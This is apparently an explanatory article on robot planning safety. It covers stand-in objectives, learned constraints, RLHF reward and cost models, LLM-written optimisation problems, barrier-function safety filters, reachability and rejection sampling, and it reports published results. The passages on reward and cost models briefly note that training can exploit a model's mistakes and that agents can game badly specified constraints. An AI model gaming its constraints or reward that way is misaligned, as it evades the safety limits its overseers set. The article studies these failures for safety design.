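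A poor objective adds to this danger because it affects which limits the plan reaches. Optimising a stand-in that counts only minutes drives the robot towards its limits on speed, tilt and clearance at once. The family also likes a calm dinner, so optimising the family's actual objective might have kept the robot well inside all three.

### Learning an objective or a constraint from demonstrations

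The designer can try to infer the weights from people's behaviour instead of choosing them. Inverse reinforcement learning, which control engineers call inverse optimal control, looks for an objective under which the recorded behaviour would be the best choice. In a typical version, the designer lists features such as time and noise, and the program estimates their weights, computes the best plan under those weights, compares it with the recordings and adjusts the weights. Because many objectives can fit the same recordings, the program needs a further assumption, often that people are more likely to choose better plans. If the list of features is incomplete, the learned objective has the faults that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe.

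Learned objectives are a poor way to express safety limits. Chou points out in *Safely Integrating Perception, Planning, and Control for Robust Learning-Based Robot Autonomy* that inverse optimal control softens hard constraints. It turns "never collide" into a penalty for colliding, so a robot may accept a collision if doing so improves the rest of its objective enough.

The alternative is to learn the constraints themselves. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) describes a method that relies on the fact that good plans tend to lie at the limits of what is allowed. Suppose the learner knows that carrying a glass at speed u has cost (u − 3)², which is lowest at 3, and sees a person carry it at 2. The person would have gone faster if allowed, so there must be a limit at exactly 2. In general, the method searches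 for constraints and multipliers that make every recorded plan locally optimal, meaning that no small permitted change would improve it. It then marks a state as safe only if every constraint that fits the recordings allows it. If the designer chose the right general form for the constraint and the recordings really are locally optimal, every state marked as safe is safe.

The learner can infer less about the constraints when it is unsure of the cost. If the person's ideal speed might have been 2, the recording is consistent with there being no speed limit, and it shows only that 2 is safe. In an experiment with paths around an obstacle, Chou and colleagues compared two families of cost functions. One had only 2 unknown parameters but allowed for people who prefer longer paths. Such people might take a detour even without an obstacle, so the learner could establish nothing about the obstacle.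 The other had 20 unknown parameters, but every function in it penalised longer paths, so only an obstacle could explain the detour, and the learner recovered it exactly.

The researchers also taught a simulated seven-jointed robot bartender using five imperfect human demonstrations in virtual reality. The program took 17.2 seconds to estimate 15 numbers that described the edges of the bar, how far a drink could tilt and how close the arm could come to a customer. The safety guarantee doesn't cover imperfect demonstrations, although the safe regions tended to be conservative.

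Often so many constraints fit the recordings that a plan satisfying all of them may not exist, especially in a cluttered home. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020), the same team assigned probabilities to these constraints, planned under a chance constraint, and updated the probabilities as the robot gathered information.

Inferring constraints from demonstrations requires at least a rough idea of what the demonstrator is trying to minimise. Path length can explain why an arm goes around a vase, but not why somebody scrapes the plates before stacking them. A learner that models only path length might wrongly attribute the pause for scraping to a constraint.

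### Reward models and cost models

Developers of language models usually derive an objective from human comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the answer they prefer from each pair, developers fit a reward model that predicts these choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high predicted reward.

As the first section explained, comparisons show which answer people prefer but not by how much, so the reward model's scale comes from an assumption about how consistently people choose. The usual assumption is that an answer one unit better wins 73% of comparisons and an answer two units better wins 88%. The resulting scores reflect how many people agree on a preference, not how much it matters to them. If 95% of people prefer neatly stacked plates and 73% prefer gentler handling of an heirloom bowl, neatness is worth about 2.9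 units and gentleness 1. A robot trained to maximise the total would handle the bowl less gently if that let it stack the plates neatly.

Dai and colleagues tried to control such trades in *Safe RLHF* (2023). Annotators compared answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the team trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. Annotators also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. These labels gave the cost model a zero point, which comparisons cannot supply, so that positive costs meant harmful answers and negative costs meant harmless ones. The team then maximised expected reward while keeping expected cost below a limit, adjusting a Lagrange multiplier during training.

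This avoids a fixed weight between helpfulness and harm. But the limit applies to an average, like the budget for broken glasses, so many harmless answers can offset a very harmful one. The cost model is also a stand-in, and training can exploit its mistakes as it can a reward model's.

More recent work has not removed this weakness. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of agents built on language models, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that agents can game badly specified constraints. They also list drifting preferences, conflicting norms and unreliable evaluation as open problems for training on preferences, including newer methods that skip the separate reward model. They recommend further safeguards while the agent is running, because constraints applied in training make violations rarer but do not rule them out. The bound that Marklund and colleagues derived also applies to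 reward models fitted to people's choices, so learning the objective does not avoid it.

### Objectives written by a language model

A language model can also write the optimisation problem itself. In *Planning Anything with Rigor* (Hao, Zhang and Fan, 2024), the researchers introduced LLMFP, a system that turns a request in English into a constrained problem for a solver. In one of their tasks, a coffee company buys beans from three suppliers, roasts them at two sites and ships the coffee to three cafés, all at the lowest total cost. LLMFP works in five steps:

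1. The language model lists the goal, the decisions and the constraints, including unstated ones such as that a roastery cannot ship more coffee than it roasts.
2. It describes every variable in a fixed format, with its type, its source of data and any requirements.
3. It writes a program that passes the problem to the solver.
4. The system runs the program, and the model turns the result into a plan and comments on whether it makes sense.
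5. The model reviews its own steps, rewrites the first one it judges wrong and continues from there, up to five times.

Using GPT-4o, LLMFP found the best plan for an average of 79% of requests across five tasks with many constraints, such as the coffee problem. OpenAI's o1-preview, planning without a solver, did so for 30%. In four tasks that required a sequence of actions, such as stacking blocks, LLMFP averaged 88% and o1-preview 68%.

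When GPT-4o had to divide jobs among three robots without a solver, it always produced a valid plan but never the quickest one. With LLMFP, which gives a solver an explicit objective to optimise, it found the quickest plan in 96% of cases.

In these failures, the solver found plans that broke constraints the model had left out. When the model omitted the constraint that roasteries cannot ship coffee they haven't roasted, the cheapest plan was to deliver coffee without buying any beans. In a puzzle about pushing boxes, the generated program specified which squares were adjacent but not which weren't, so the solver treated distant squares as adjacent to get a shorter solution. Step 1 matters most when constraints are unstated. Without it, the success rate on the coffee task fell from 65% to 9%.

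Some of these comparisons are now out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), recent models were competitive with the best conventional planning programs on newly created tasks, and a separate tool checked every plan. But those tasks had precisely defined rules and goals. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) added one-sentence constraints in ordinary language to standard planning tasks, which roughly halved the performance of four reasoning models, whether they planned directly or translated the task into a formal language.

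The remaining errors are hard to catch because the program runs normally. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, attributes only 21% to 31% of failures to pure coding errors, which a solver's error messages can help fix. On one set of complex problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote programs that gave the solver a feasible problem 91.1% of the time, but only 0.5% of its formulations were correct. *NLData2Opt* (2026) found the same pattern on another benchmark, where more programs compiled than reached the right objective value.

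Language models are also poor at finding such errors in their own work. In an example from *Opt-Verifier* (2026), GPT-4o-mini had to find the largest possible flow through a network and omitted the rule that what enters a junction must leave it. Yet it correctly identified the type of problem, and it included the rule when asked for the standard formulation of that type.

ReLoop, an automatic check, changes the numbers in a constraint and tests whether the best score changes. If it doesn't, the program may have left the constraint out. According to the survey, the check raised the share of correct formulations from 22.6% to 31.1% for Claude Opus. A small change to a constraint with a multiplier of zero doesn't affect the score either, so the check can miss errors in limits that don't affect the current best plan.

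*ORSMT* (2026) compared the mathematical formulations that language models wrote with the programs they wrote to solve them. Among 1,905 outputs where the two disagreed, 1,114 programs allowed decisions that the formulation ruled out, and 203 ranked decisions differently. The extra decisions are the greater concern for safety. ReLoop had judged 1,109 of the programs that allowed them and passed 1,090.

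A request such as "clear the table the way we like it" is harder still. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that LLMFP needs a clear and detailed description, and this request contains no goal that a solver can use. The language model would have to invent the quantities and their weights. *OptArgus* (2026) lists errors that become likely then, including wrong weights, a hard limit turned into a penalty and a preference turned into a hard limit. For example, the model might allow a plan that wakes the baby if it scores well enough otherwise, or reject every plan that finishes after eight because somebody said they would prefer to be done by then.

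### When a stand-in is good enough

For many tasks, the written objective is close to the real one. The coffee company wants low costs, and a racing driver wants a short lap. If the constraints cover everything else that matters, a solver will usually find better plans than a person or a language model would.

A rough stand-in can also be enough to discard bad plans, as it was when the family could not say whether a clatter was worth one minute or three. Sometimes it is enough to choose the best plan. A designer can check this by running the solver with several plausible sets of weights. If they all lead to the same plan, the exact weights don't matter, though the test does not cover attributes that every set leaves out.

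It helps to optimise less when the stand-in is less reliable. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that starts from a range of harmless policies and pays a penalty for departing from them. They prove that even a little information about what people want allows some stand-in to improve on the starting policies, provided the penalty is strong enough and some of those policies are better than others. Developers of language models do something similar when they penalise departures from the pretrained model or stop training early. The theorem does not specify how strong the penalty should be, so developers have to find out by checking the results against something other than the stand-in.

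## Correcting a proposed action as little as possible

A solver needs something to minimise, but it does not have to be a measure of how well the robot clears the table. A safety filter minimises the distance between the action that the base policy proposes, aₚ, and the action that the robot carries out, a:

minimise ‖a − aₚ‖² subject to c(s, a) ≥ 0

Here s is the current state, and ‖a − aₚ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two actions, joint by joint. If the proposal meets the constraint, the solver returns it unchanged, because its distance from itself is zero. Otherwise the solver returns the nearest action that meets the constraint. If the constraint is linear in the action, the problem is convex. The family's preferences about a cleared table affect the problem only through aₚ.

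The nearest safe action is a cautious choice when nobody knows how good the alternatives are. Suppose changing an action by one unit never changes its value to the family by more than L. Then an action at distance r from the proposal is at most Lr worse, and the nearest safe action has the smallest such bound. But the bound is too loose to be useful if L is large, as it is when a slight change of direction sends the arm to the wrong side of a vase or leaves the robot in a position the base policy cannot handle.

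### The barrier condition

A constraint that only checks whether the robot is touching something now comes too late to help. Engineers therefore use a control barrier function B, which gives every state a number that is zero or more in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter lets B fall, but no faster than in proportion to what is left of it:

dB/dt ≥ −αB

If B fell as fast as the condition allows, it would follow the curve B(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never crosses it. Actions that meet the condition keep B on or above that curve, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there, as long as such an action is always available.

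Suppose the robot is moving towards a wall, and let B be its distance d from the wall in metres. A speed of v towards the wall reduces d at the rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ αd. With α = 0.5 per second, the speed limit at 1 metre from the wall is 0.5 metres per second. If the base policy proposes 0.8 there, the filter reduces it to 0.5, but it does not change a proposed speed of 0.3. At 10 centimetres, the limit falls to 0.05 metres per second. Movement along the wall does not affect d, so the filter does not change it.

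The Lagrange multiplier of this problem, 0.6, is the rate at which the squared correction shrinks as the limit loosens. It is not the number of minutes the family loses because of the limit.

Computers act in steps, so they need a version of the condition for a step of length Δt. Ravula and Ramesh (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, use:

B(next state) ≥ (1 − αΔt) B(current state)

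With α = 0.5 and steps of 0.1 seconds, the robot may use up at most 5% of its remaining margin in each step. If the margin is 1 metre, moving towards the obstacle at 0.5 metres per second reduces it to 0.95 metres, which is exactly the limit, while 0.8 metres per second reduces it to 0.92 and breaks the limit. A small α makes the robot approach very cautiously, and an αΔt near 1 lets it use nearly the whole margin in one step.

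A filter removes the need to write down the objective, but somebody still has to define what is unsafe by supplying B. Distance and tilt are easy to measure, but a rule about greasy pans needs a component that can recognise a greasy pan, and some recent filters use a language model to do this.

### States from which failure is unavoidable

The rule for the wall assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. If it can slow down by at most 0.5 metres per second every second, stopping from a speed of v takes v²/(2 × 0.5) = v² metres, which is 0.64 metres at 0.8 metres per second. A robot half a metre from the wall at that speed hasn't touched anything yet, but no filter can prevent the collision.

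Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a method for finding all such states. It starts from a function l(x) that gives the safety margin in state x, here the distance to the wall, and computes a value function:

V(x) = the maximum, over all ways of controlling the robot, of the smallest l it will ever reach

A robot heading towards the wall can do no better than brake as hard as possible, so V = d − v². At 0.8 metres per second, V is 0.36 at a distance of 1 metre and −0.14 at half a metre. Where V is negative, failure is unavoidable. The remaining states form the largest set within which a controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely.

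The simplest filter based on V lets the base policy act freely until V is about to drop below zero. Then, instead of adjusting the proposed action, it switches to the policy that achieves the maximum, which here means full braking. At 1 metre from the wall this allows a speed of 1 metre per second, twice what the barrier rule allowed. The drawback is that the filter brakes as hard as it can whenever it intervenes, which could spill a full glass the robot is holding. A designer can make the intervention gentler by using V as the barrier function, so that the limits tighten gradually.

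Computing V exactly is possible only for small systems. According to *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), methods that divide the states into a grid typically work for fewer than six dimensions. An arm with seven joints has 14 dimensions, because each joint has a position and a velocity. A grid for this arm with 100 points along each dimension would have 10²⁸ points. Researchers therefore train a neural network to approximate V and give up the guarantee.

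*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) trains the filter inside a learned model of the robot, so that it can learn where failure is unavoidable with far fewer real failures. A state is viable if some policy would keep the robot from failing for a set time with probability at least 1 − δ, which is a chance constraint. The learned model is an ensemble of networks, and the filter treats states where the networks disagree as dangerous. In training, the filter receives a reward of 1 for every step spent in safe and familiar states and a large penalty for leaving them, and a further term discourages it from ruling out more actions than necessary. As the robot gathers data, more states become familiar and the filter becomes less restrictive. On two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and controlling a walking robot, this method cut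 failures during training at least a hundredfold compared with established safe learning methods.

### Why the nearest action can be a bad one

Suppose the arm is heading straight for a vase and can miss it by turning 10 degrees left or 12 degrees right. The filter turns it left because that is the smaller turn. If the gap on the left ends at a wall, the arm will have to come back, and turning right would have been better. A minimal-correction filter works as if the family's second choice were the nearest safe action, but a base policy's behaviour may not show what that choice is.

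Which action counts as nearest also depends on how the designer measures distance. Turning the shoulder by 0.1 radians moves a hand 80 centimetres away by 8 centimetres. Turning the wrist by the same amount may hardly move the glass but can tilt it by almost 6 degrees. The plain sum of squares treats these two corrections as equal. The designer can weight the joints differently, but the weights are guesses about what matters to the task, as they were in the weighted sums of minutes and clatters. The distance is itself a stand-in objective, but it is less dangerous than most because minimising it keeps the robot close to what the base policy would have done.

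### Corrections that lead to unfamiliar states

The larger problem is that one correction can lead to another. Many robots now use a diffusion policy, a model trained on human demonstrations that produces a short sequence of actions by starting with random numbers and removing noise step by step. It has learned what to do only in situations like those demonstrated. If a barrier filter pushes the arm sideways, away from a person's hand, the camera may show a view that no demonstration contained. The policy's next proposal is then likely to be worse and may also need correcting.

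Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, keep the robot on its intended path and change only how fast it moves along it. Their filter, PACS, works as follows:

1. The policy generates a sequence of actions, and PACS turns it into the fastest smooth motion through the same points that respects the robot's physical limits.
2. Up to a thousand times a second, PACS takes the next bit of this motion and adds a braking manoeuvre along the same path.
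3. It computes every place that the robot and the person could occupy during that time, allowing for measurement errors and the person's top speed.
4. If the two regions never overlap while the robot has enough energy to do harm, the robot carries out the next bit of the motion. Otherwise it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

The safety argument is by induction. The robot starts with a braking manoeuvre that has passed the safety check, and at every later moment it has either a new one that has passed or the rest of the old one. The argument depends on the assumed limits, so a person who moves faster than the model allows can still get hurt. The researchers also left velocity out of the policy's observations so that slowing the robot down doesn't make them unfamiliar to the policy.

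On three simulated manipulation tasks, with a ball moving around the table as the obstacle, the diffusion policy succeeded in 69% of runs when PACS ruled out all contact and in 72% when PACS allowed contact at harmless energies. With a barrier-function filter instead of PACS, it succeeded in 4%. On the easiest task, lifting an object, it succeeded in 97% of runs with PACS under the no-contact rule and in 11% with the barrier filter. On the other two tasks, it never succeeded with the barrier filter.

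A real robot arm then sorted blocks while a person took other blocks from the same table. It succeeded in 80% of 30 runs with PACS and 43% with the barrier filter, a much narrower gap than in simulation. The recorded paths of the robot's hand support the explanation, because they show the barrier filter pushing the robot out of the region covered by the demonstrations, often permanently. Both comparisons involve only one barrier filter, so they do not show that every such filter would do as badly.

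PACS had almost no effect on success across the hardware tests, which included taking blocks from a moving hand and putting a fork into the mouth of a printed face. The policies succeeded in 79% of runs without a filter and 80% with PACS. Without a filter, every run broke the safety condition at some point, and the robot spent 56% of the time in violation. There were no violations with PACS. In the simulated tasks, however, a standard controller with no safety check succeeded in 91% of runs, but only 70% succeeded when the robot followed PACS's smoothed joint motions with the safety check switched off. Römer and colleagues suspect that small errors in converting hand movements into joint movements caused the drop.

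A learned barrier may also be applied to states outside its training data. Ravula and Ramesh trained one for a planner that works in a latent space, a neural network's compressed description of the arm's positions. When a planned step breaks the barrier condition, their filter moves it along the gradient of B. If B is 0.2 too low and rises by 2 per unit of distance, a move of 0.1 corrects the step, provided B is nearly linear over that distance. With one fixed obstacle, 75.6% of plans reached the target without a collision, 12 percentage points more than with the best of 35 versions of a learned collision classifier. With randomly placed obstacles, only 33% did. The barrier was trained on steps from a planner that ignored obstacles, and the corrections took the planner to states those steps had never reached.

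### Robots that stop and stay stopped

A filter can also keep a robot safe but stop it from completing its task. Suppose a chair stands directly between the robot and the sink, and the base policy proposes driving straight ahead. The barrier condition lowers the robot's speed as it nears the chair. The filter doesn't add sideways movement, because the proposal contains none and adding some would only take the action further from the proposal. Each action is the best solution to the filter's problem, but the robot only creeps towards the chair. The scene in front of it hardly changes, so the base policy keeps proposing the same action.

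Ravula and Ramesh report that the same effect depends on how α is tuned. As α approaches zero, their condition forbids any loss of margin and the planner stalls near obstacles. A larger α lets the robot get closer to the chair but does not get it around. They got their best results with α between 0.10 and 0.20, because higher values allowed steps so large that the linear correction failed and the arm collided. PACS never leaves the path, so it cannot go around an obstacle at all. It suits obstacles that move away, such as a person's hand, and Römer and colleagues leave replanning around stationary ones to future work.

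Stopping too often is expensive in industry, even when the robot starts again. In September 2026, Mynavi News, a Japanese news site, reported that Hitachi had developed a barrier-based filter for AI that controls factories, energy systems and railways. During design, Hitachi's system uses specifications to map how equipment, functions and controls are connected, then uses the map to identify hazards and extract safety constraints. During operation, the filter checks each command against conditions on stopping distance, speed, acceleration and distance from obstacles, and changes it only as much as needed to meet them. If no correction is enough, a separate safety device stops the machine.

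In a simulation of automated vehicles working among people and other machines, this reduced excessive stops by 89% compared with a conventional emergency-stop system. Some reduction is unsurprising, because an emergency-stop system can only stop, even when the hazard is small. The figure measures how well the machines keep running, not how many accidents the filter prevents.

### Constraints that the solver fails to meet

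A filter that checks only the next action could do worse than a planner that handles safety and the task together. Wang and colleagues tested this on a task with a written objective, in which a simulated arm with weakened motors had to move a heavy load to a target without hitting a cylinder. Their planner minimised the distance to the target over a short horizon and required each plan to end in a state where a learned V was at least 0.05. If V were exact and the arm started in the safe set, a feasible plan would always exist.

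They compared it with the same planner without the learned constraint, both alone and followed by a filter that used the same learned V. They tested each alternative in 100 runs at five horizons. The table gives the percentage of runs without a collision.

| Steps planned ahead | Planner alone | V as a constraint in the planner | V in a filter after the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53 | 80 | 80 |
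| 8 | 70 | 81 | 83 |
| 10 | 81 | 84 | 88 |
| 12 | 83 | 84 | 90 |
| 15 | 84 | 88 | 82 |

The learned constraint helped most when the planning horizon was short. But the filter was at least as safe as the planner with this constraint at every horizon except the longest. This is because, in 72 of that planner's 83 failures, the solver returned a plan that violated the learned constraint while the arm was still inside the learned safe set, and a collision followed. If the learned V was correct, a feasible plan existed in those cases and the solver did not find it.

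Wang and colleagues give several reasons. The problem isn't convex, so the solver works through a series of simpler approximations and may never reach a feasible plan. The true V has kinks where its gradient is undefined, and although the network that approximates it is smooth, its output can change sharply over a short distance. A larger safety margin doesn't necessarily help, because the stricter constraint is harder to satisfy and can make the solver unstable. The filter also uses the learned V, but it only has to find the next action.

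On a real arm with a virtual obstacle, the planner with the constraint avoided the obstacle in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 4 for the filter and 3 for the planner alone. The filter's advantage in simulation may therefore not carry over to hardware, though ten runs per method are too few to say which is safer in general.

### When no action is safe

If somebody pushes the robot hard enough, V may become negative. Then no action meets the constraint, so the filter's problem has no solution. PACS avoids this by always keeping a verified braking manoeuvre, but a humanoid robot that is falling over cannot simply brake.

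Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, replace the solver with a neural network trained to correct actions in a way that remains defined in such cases. A second network, the safety critic, estimates Q(s, a), the worst harm that will occur if the robot takes action a and then does its best to limit the damage. Harm above zero means a violation. The filter learns to minimise:

‖a − aₚ‖² + λ max(0, Q(s, a) + δ)

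The margin δ allows for errors in Q. When some action is safe enough, a large λ makes the network output one near the proposal. When none is, the second term is always positive, and training favours the least harmful action instead. Staying close to the proposal can lower the loss by at most D², where D is the greatest distance between any two actions, so the output's harm exceeds the minimum by at most D²/λ. If the action is a single number between −1 and 1, D² is 4, and with λ = 400 the extra harm is at most 0.01. This bound assumes a perfectly trained network and applies to harm as estimated by the critic.

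Using a penalty brings back the problem of choosing its weight, λ. In a one-dimensional test where the reward drew the robot out of the safe zone, all runs that could be safe were safe at the chosen λ, but only 0.01% of them were at a quarter of that value. Doubling the chosen λ hardly affected performance, so in this test a designer can err on the high side.

The researchers also tested FAITH on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to stay out of areas representing people. When the robot was walking, FAITH kept 99.95% of runs safe, compared with 80.37% without a filter, and retained 97% of the unfiltered reward. A well-tuned barrier filter with a much simpler model of the robot kept 99.71% of runs safe, with almost the same reward. When the robot was pushed at the start, 85.45% of runs were safe with FAITH, 84.52% with the best barrier filter and 21.53% without a filter. In runs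 where every method failed, the robot intruded 40% less deeply with FAITH than without a filter, and 7% less deeply than with the best barrier filter.

FAITH achieved this partly by letting the robot fall. The researchers defined safety as keeping clear of the person, so when a push was too strong, the robot stopped trying to balance and fell away from them. This reduced its reward to 80, compared with about 115 for the barrier filters. The researchers saw the same behaviour on a real humanoid but did not measure how often it worked. Their definition of safety also does not cover how hard the robot hits someone.

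### Training the policy together with its filter

Most of the problems so far arise because the base policy was trained without the filter. If it trains with the filter running, it can learn to propose turning right past the vase, which works better. Its training then also includes the states that follow a correction.

In theory, this removes the loss entirely. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. Every safe policy therefore remains available to the learner and no unsafe policy does, so the best return with the filter equals the best return of any safe policy. Zhang and colleagues use this result to justify training FAITH's task policy through its filter, with no safety term in the reward. It no longer matters that the filter picks the nearest action, because a fully trained policy rarely needs correcting.

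The researchers compared policies with and without this training on a standard task where a simulated car earns reward by driving in a circle within boundaries. The average return was 19.2 when the policy learned through the filter and 9.0 when the filter was added afterwards. The share of safe runs was also slightly lower when the filter was added afterwards, at 98.4% instead of 100%.

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, in which an opponent may try to exploit the filter. Two four-legged robots compete to reach each other's end of a small field, and a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a filter against a simulated adversary that tries to make the robot fail. The filter searches for an action close to the proposal that a safety critic accepts, and uses a learned fallback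 action if it finds none. The researchers then trained the playing policies with this filter in place. They proved that with perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among safe policies in the original game, so no safe opponent can exploit it.

The resulting policy won 76.5% of its games against a pool of opponents, and 90% of its games were free of violations. The best of the policies trained without a filter won 56%. Adding the same filter to those policies after training raised their safety rates by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. These policies often kept proposing unsafe actions, which the filter repeatedly overrode.

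Adding a filter after training did more damage in a version with one attacker and one defender. The win rate of the strongest policy trained without a filter fell from 68.1% to 46.0%, while its safety rate stayed at about 69%. The policy trained with the filter won 77.5% of the time, with a safety rate of 87.9%. On a real robot facing a human opponent, it succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts in each role, with 8 safe runs as attacker and 9 as defender. A safety rate of around 90% shows that a learned filter can be far from perfect.

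All of this training requires a reward. The four-legged robots get 1 point for a touchdown, and the humanoid gets a score for walking at the requested speed. For the dinner table, any such reward would be another stand-in for the real objective, and the filter would guard only against dangers that somebody has defined. A policy that learns by imitation could instead learn from demonstrations that people give while the filter is running, which would include the filter's corrections and what people do after them. Römer and colleagues point out that the large existing collections of demonstrations include neither. For a base policy trained on those collections, it is safer to make corrections that keep it close to its training data, as PACS does, or to request another proposal.

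## Sampling many plans and discarding the unsafe ones

Rejection sampling draws plans from the base policy one at a time and discards each one that fails the safety check, until one passes. The check only has to return yes or no, and no step needs a formula for how good a plan is. The policy has to vary its proposals, because one that always carries glasses at speed 3 will propose that speed on every draw.

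Suppose a robot is carrying a full glass that spills at speeds above 2, and its policy chooses speed 1 in 10% of plans, speed 2 in 30% and speed 3 in 60%. Rejection removes the plans at speed 3 and keeps the ratio between the others, so the robot uses speed 1 in 25% of the remaining plans and speed 2 in 75%. A minimal-correction filter would instead lower speed 3 to speed 2, so the robot would use speed 2 in 90% of plans.

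The difference matters more at the vase. The filter turned the arm left because that was the smaller correction, and it would have done so even if the gap on the left ended at a wall. If the people in the demonstrations usually went right to avoid that wall, most of the safe sampled plans will go right too.

### Why the result stays close to the policy

Among all methods that always produce safe plans, rejection sampling changes the policy least, if the measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions r and p over plans u, it is:

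KL(r ‖ p) = Σ r(u) log(r(u) / p(u))

This is the average, over plans drawn from r, of the logarithm of the ratio of each plan's probability under r to its probability under p. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

Let s be the probability that a plan drawn from the policy p is safe. For every safe plan, p(u) = s × p(u | safe). Putting this into the definition gives, for any r that produces only safe plans:

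KL(r ‖ p) = KL(r ‖ p(· | safe)) + log(1/s)

The last term is the same for every r. The other term on the right reaches its minimum of zero when r equals p(· | safe), the distribution that rejection sampling draws from. In the glass example s is 0.4, so rejection sampling has a divergence of log 2.5, or about 0.92, compared with 0.99 for the minimal-correction filter.

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) treats this distribution as the ideal for a language model that must always meet a constraint. Any two safe plans keep the relative frequency they had before, so the policy's existing tendencies take the place of an objective. The robot will choose better plans more often if the people in the recordings did, but it will also bang the plates together if they did, unless the check rejects such plans.

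Rejecting plans can also make faults that the check ignores more common. If a fraction s of plans pass, each of those plans becomes 1/s times as likely as before. If one plan in a hundred passes, a fault that occurred on one evening in a thousand could occur on one in ten, in the worst case where every plan with that fault passes.

The planner has to reject whole plans to get this distribution. Suppose half the policy's plans pass the vase on the left and half on the right, and 10% of the left plans and 90% of the right plans are safe. If the planner rejects whole plans, the arm goes right 90% of the time. A planner that checks one action at a time accepts a first step to either side, since neither step touches anything, so it goes left half the time. When it does, it has to find one of the rare safe ways to continue.

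### How many draws it takes

If plans are drawn independently and each is safe with probability s, the chance that none of N plans is safe is (1 − s)^N. With 16 draws, that is about 3% when one plan in five is safe and about 85% when one in a hundred is. Getting the chance below 1% takes 21 draws in the first case and 459 in the second. When no sampled plan is safe, the planner needs a fallback action, such as holding the glass still.

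Sampled plans are less likely to be safe the longer they are. If each step of a 50-step plan has an independent 97% chance of being safe, about one plan in five is safe. At 90% per step, it is about one in 190.

The formula needs the value of s for the robot's current scene, and an average over many scenes can be misleading. For example, if every plan is safe in a fifth of the scenes and no plan is safe in the rest, one plan in five is safe on average, but the planner fails in 80% of scenes however many plans it samples.

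Better proposals mean that fewer samples are discarded. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* describes GUARD, which first builds a second model that approximates the ideal distribution, then applies rejection sampling to that model's output. Every accepted output still satisfies the constraint because the check is unchanged. The original policy's preferences are preserved only to the extent that the second model reproduces them.

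### Planners that need only a collision test

Robot planners have used random sampling since the 1990s. Many of them draw positions at random from everything the arm could do, so they have no habits to preserve. A rapidly-exploring random tree, as Gammelli and colleagues describe it, starts with the arm's current position and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random position of the arm.
2. Find the nearest position already in the tree.
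3. Move a short way from there towards the random position.
4. Add the new position to the tree if the movement causes no collision.

The planner stops when a branch reaches the goal. A probabilistic roadmap first samples many positions, links neighbours if the robot can move between them without colliding, and then searches the resulting network for a route. The robot can reuse the roadmap for every trip to the sink until somebody moves the furniture.

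Both methods treat the collision test as a black box and don't need a description of the whole free space, which makes them practical for arms with many joints. Both are also probabilistically complete: if a path exists, the probability of missing it approaches zero as the number of samples grows. Gammelli and colleagues point out that this guarantees nothing for any finite number of samples. Narrow passages are the usual difficulty. If the only way past the chairs takes up 0.1% of the space of positions, 1,000 uniform samples will all miss it 37% of the time. Failing to find a path therefore doesn't prove that none exists.

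These planners do without a written objective mostly because they take on tasks that hardly need one. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Tensor Factorization for Optimization Problems in Robotics* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) criticises them as tied to narrow aims such as path length, feasibility and collision avoidance. For example, a tree planner can get a plate to the sink without touching a chair, but nothing in it would make the robot scrape the plate first.

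### Planners that need a cost

Other samplers give each plan a number instead of a yes or no. In the cross-entropy method, the planner draws many action sequences from a bell curve, simulates them, keeps the best few, refits the curve to those, and draws again. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) is similar, but gives more weight to sequences with better scores. Neither method needs gradients, so the scoring function can be any program that returns a number. It has to be a program because six rounds of 512 sequences require 3,072 evaluations for one decision, far more than any family could supply.

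A planner can add safety by ranking every unsafe sequence below every safe one. It still has to check the plan it carries out, because the average of two safe sequences can be unsafe. If half the best sequences pass the vase on the left and half on the right, their average goes straight into it.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) compares these samplers with a solver on a simulated robot that drives to a series of goals among hazards. Every planner used the same learned world model, learned reward and barrier condition. The solver repeatedly solved a convex approximation of the problem around its current plan, using each solution as the next plan. It started from a plan that a small MPPI run had found with 512 sequences per round. The pure samplers got the same computing time, which let them draw 128 times as many sequences.

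In the main comparison, over 240 matched episodes, the solver broke a constraint in 21% of episodes and each sampler did so in 25%. The difference is small enough to be chance. It also depended on the learned model. Across all six models that Younger trained for this horizon, the solver and the samplers broke constraints about equally often, and on four of them the samplers were slightly safer. When the solver started from its own previous plan instead of a sampled one, it broke constraints in 58% of episodes. So even the solver's safety came mostly from sampling.

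The solver earned more reward when it planned 20 or 30 steps ahead instead of 10. But at 20 steps, samplers with only 512 sequences per round earned about as much reward as the solver and planned far faster. Sampling more sequences did not reliably improve safety. On one of the two tasks, going from 512 to 65,536 sequences per round raised the cross-entropy method's violation rate from 18% to 26%.

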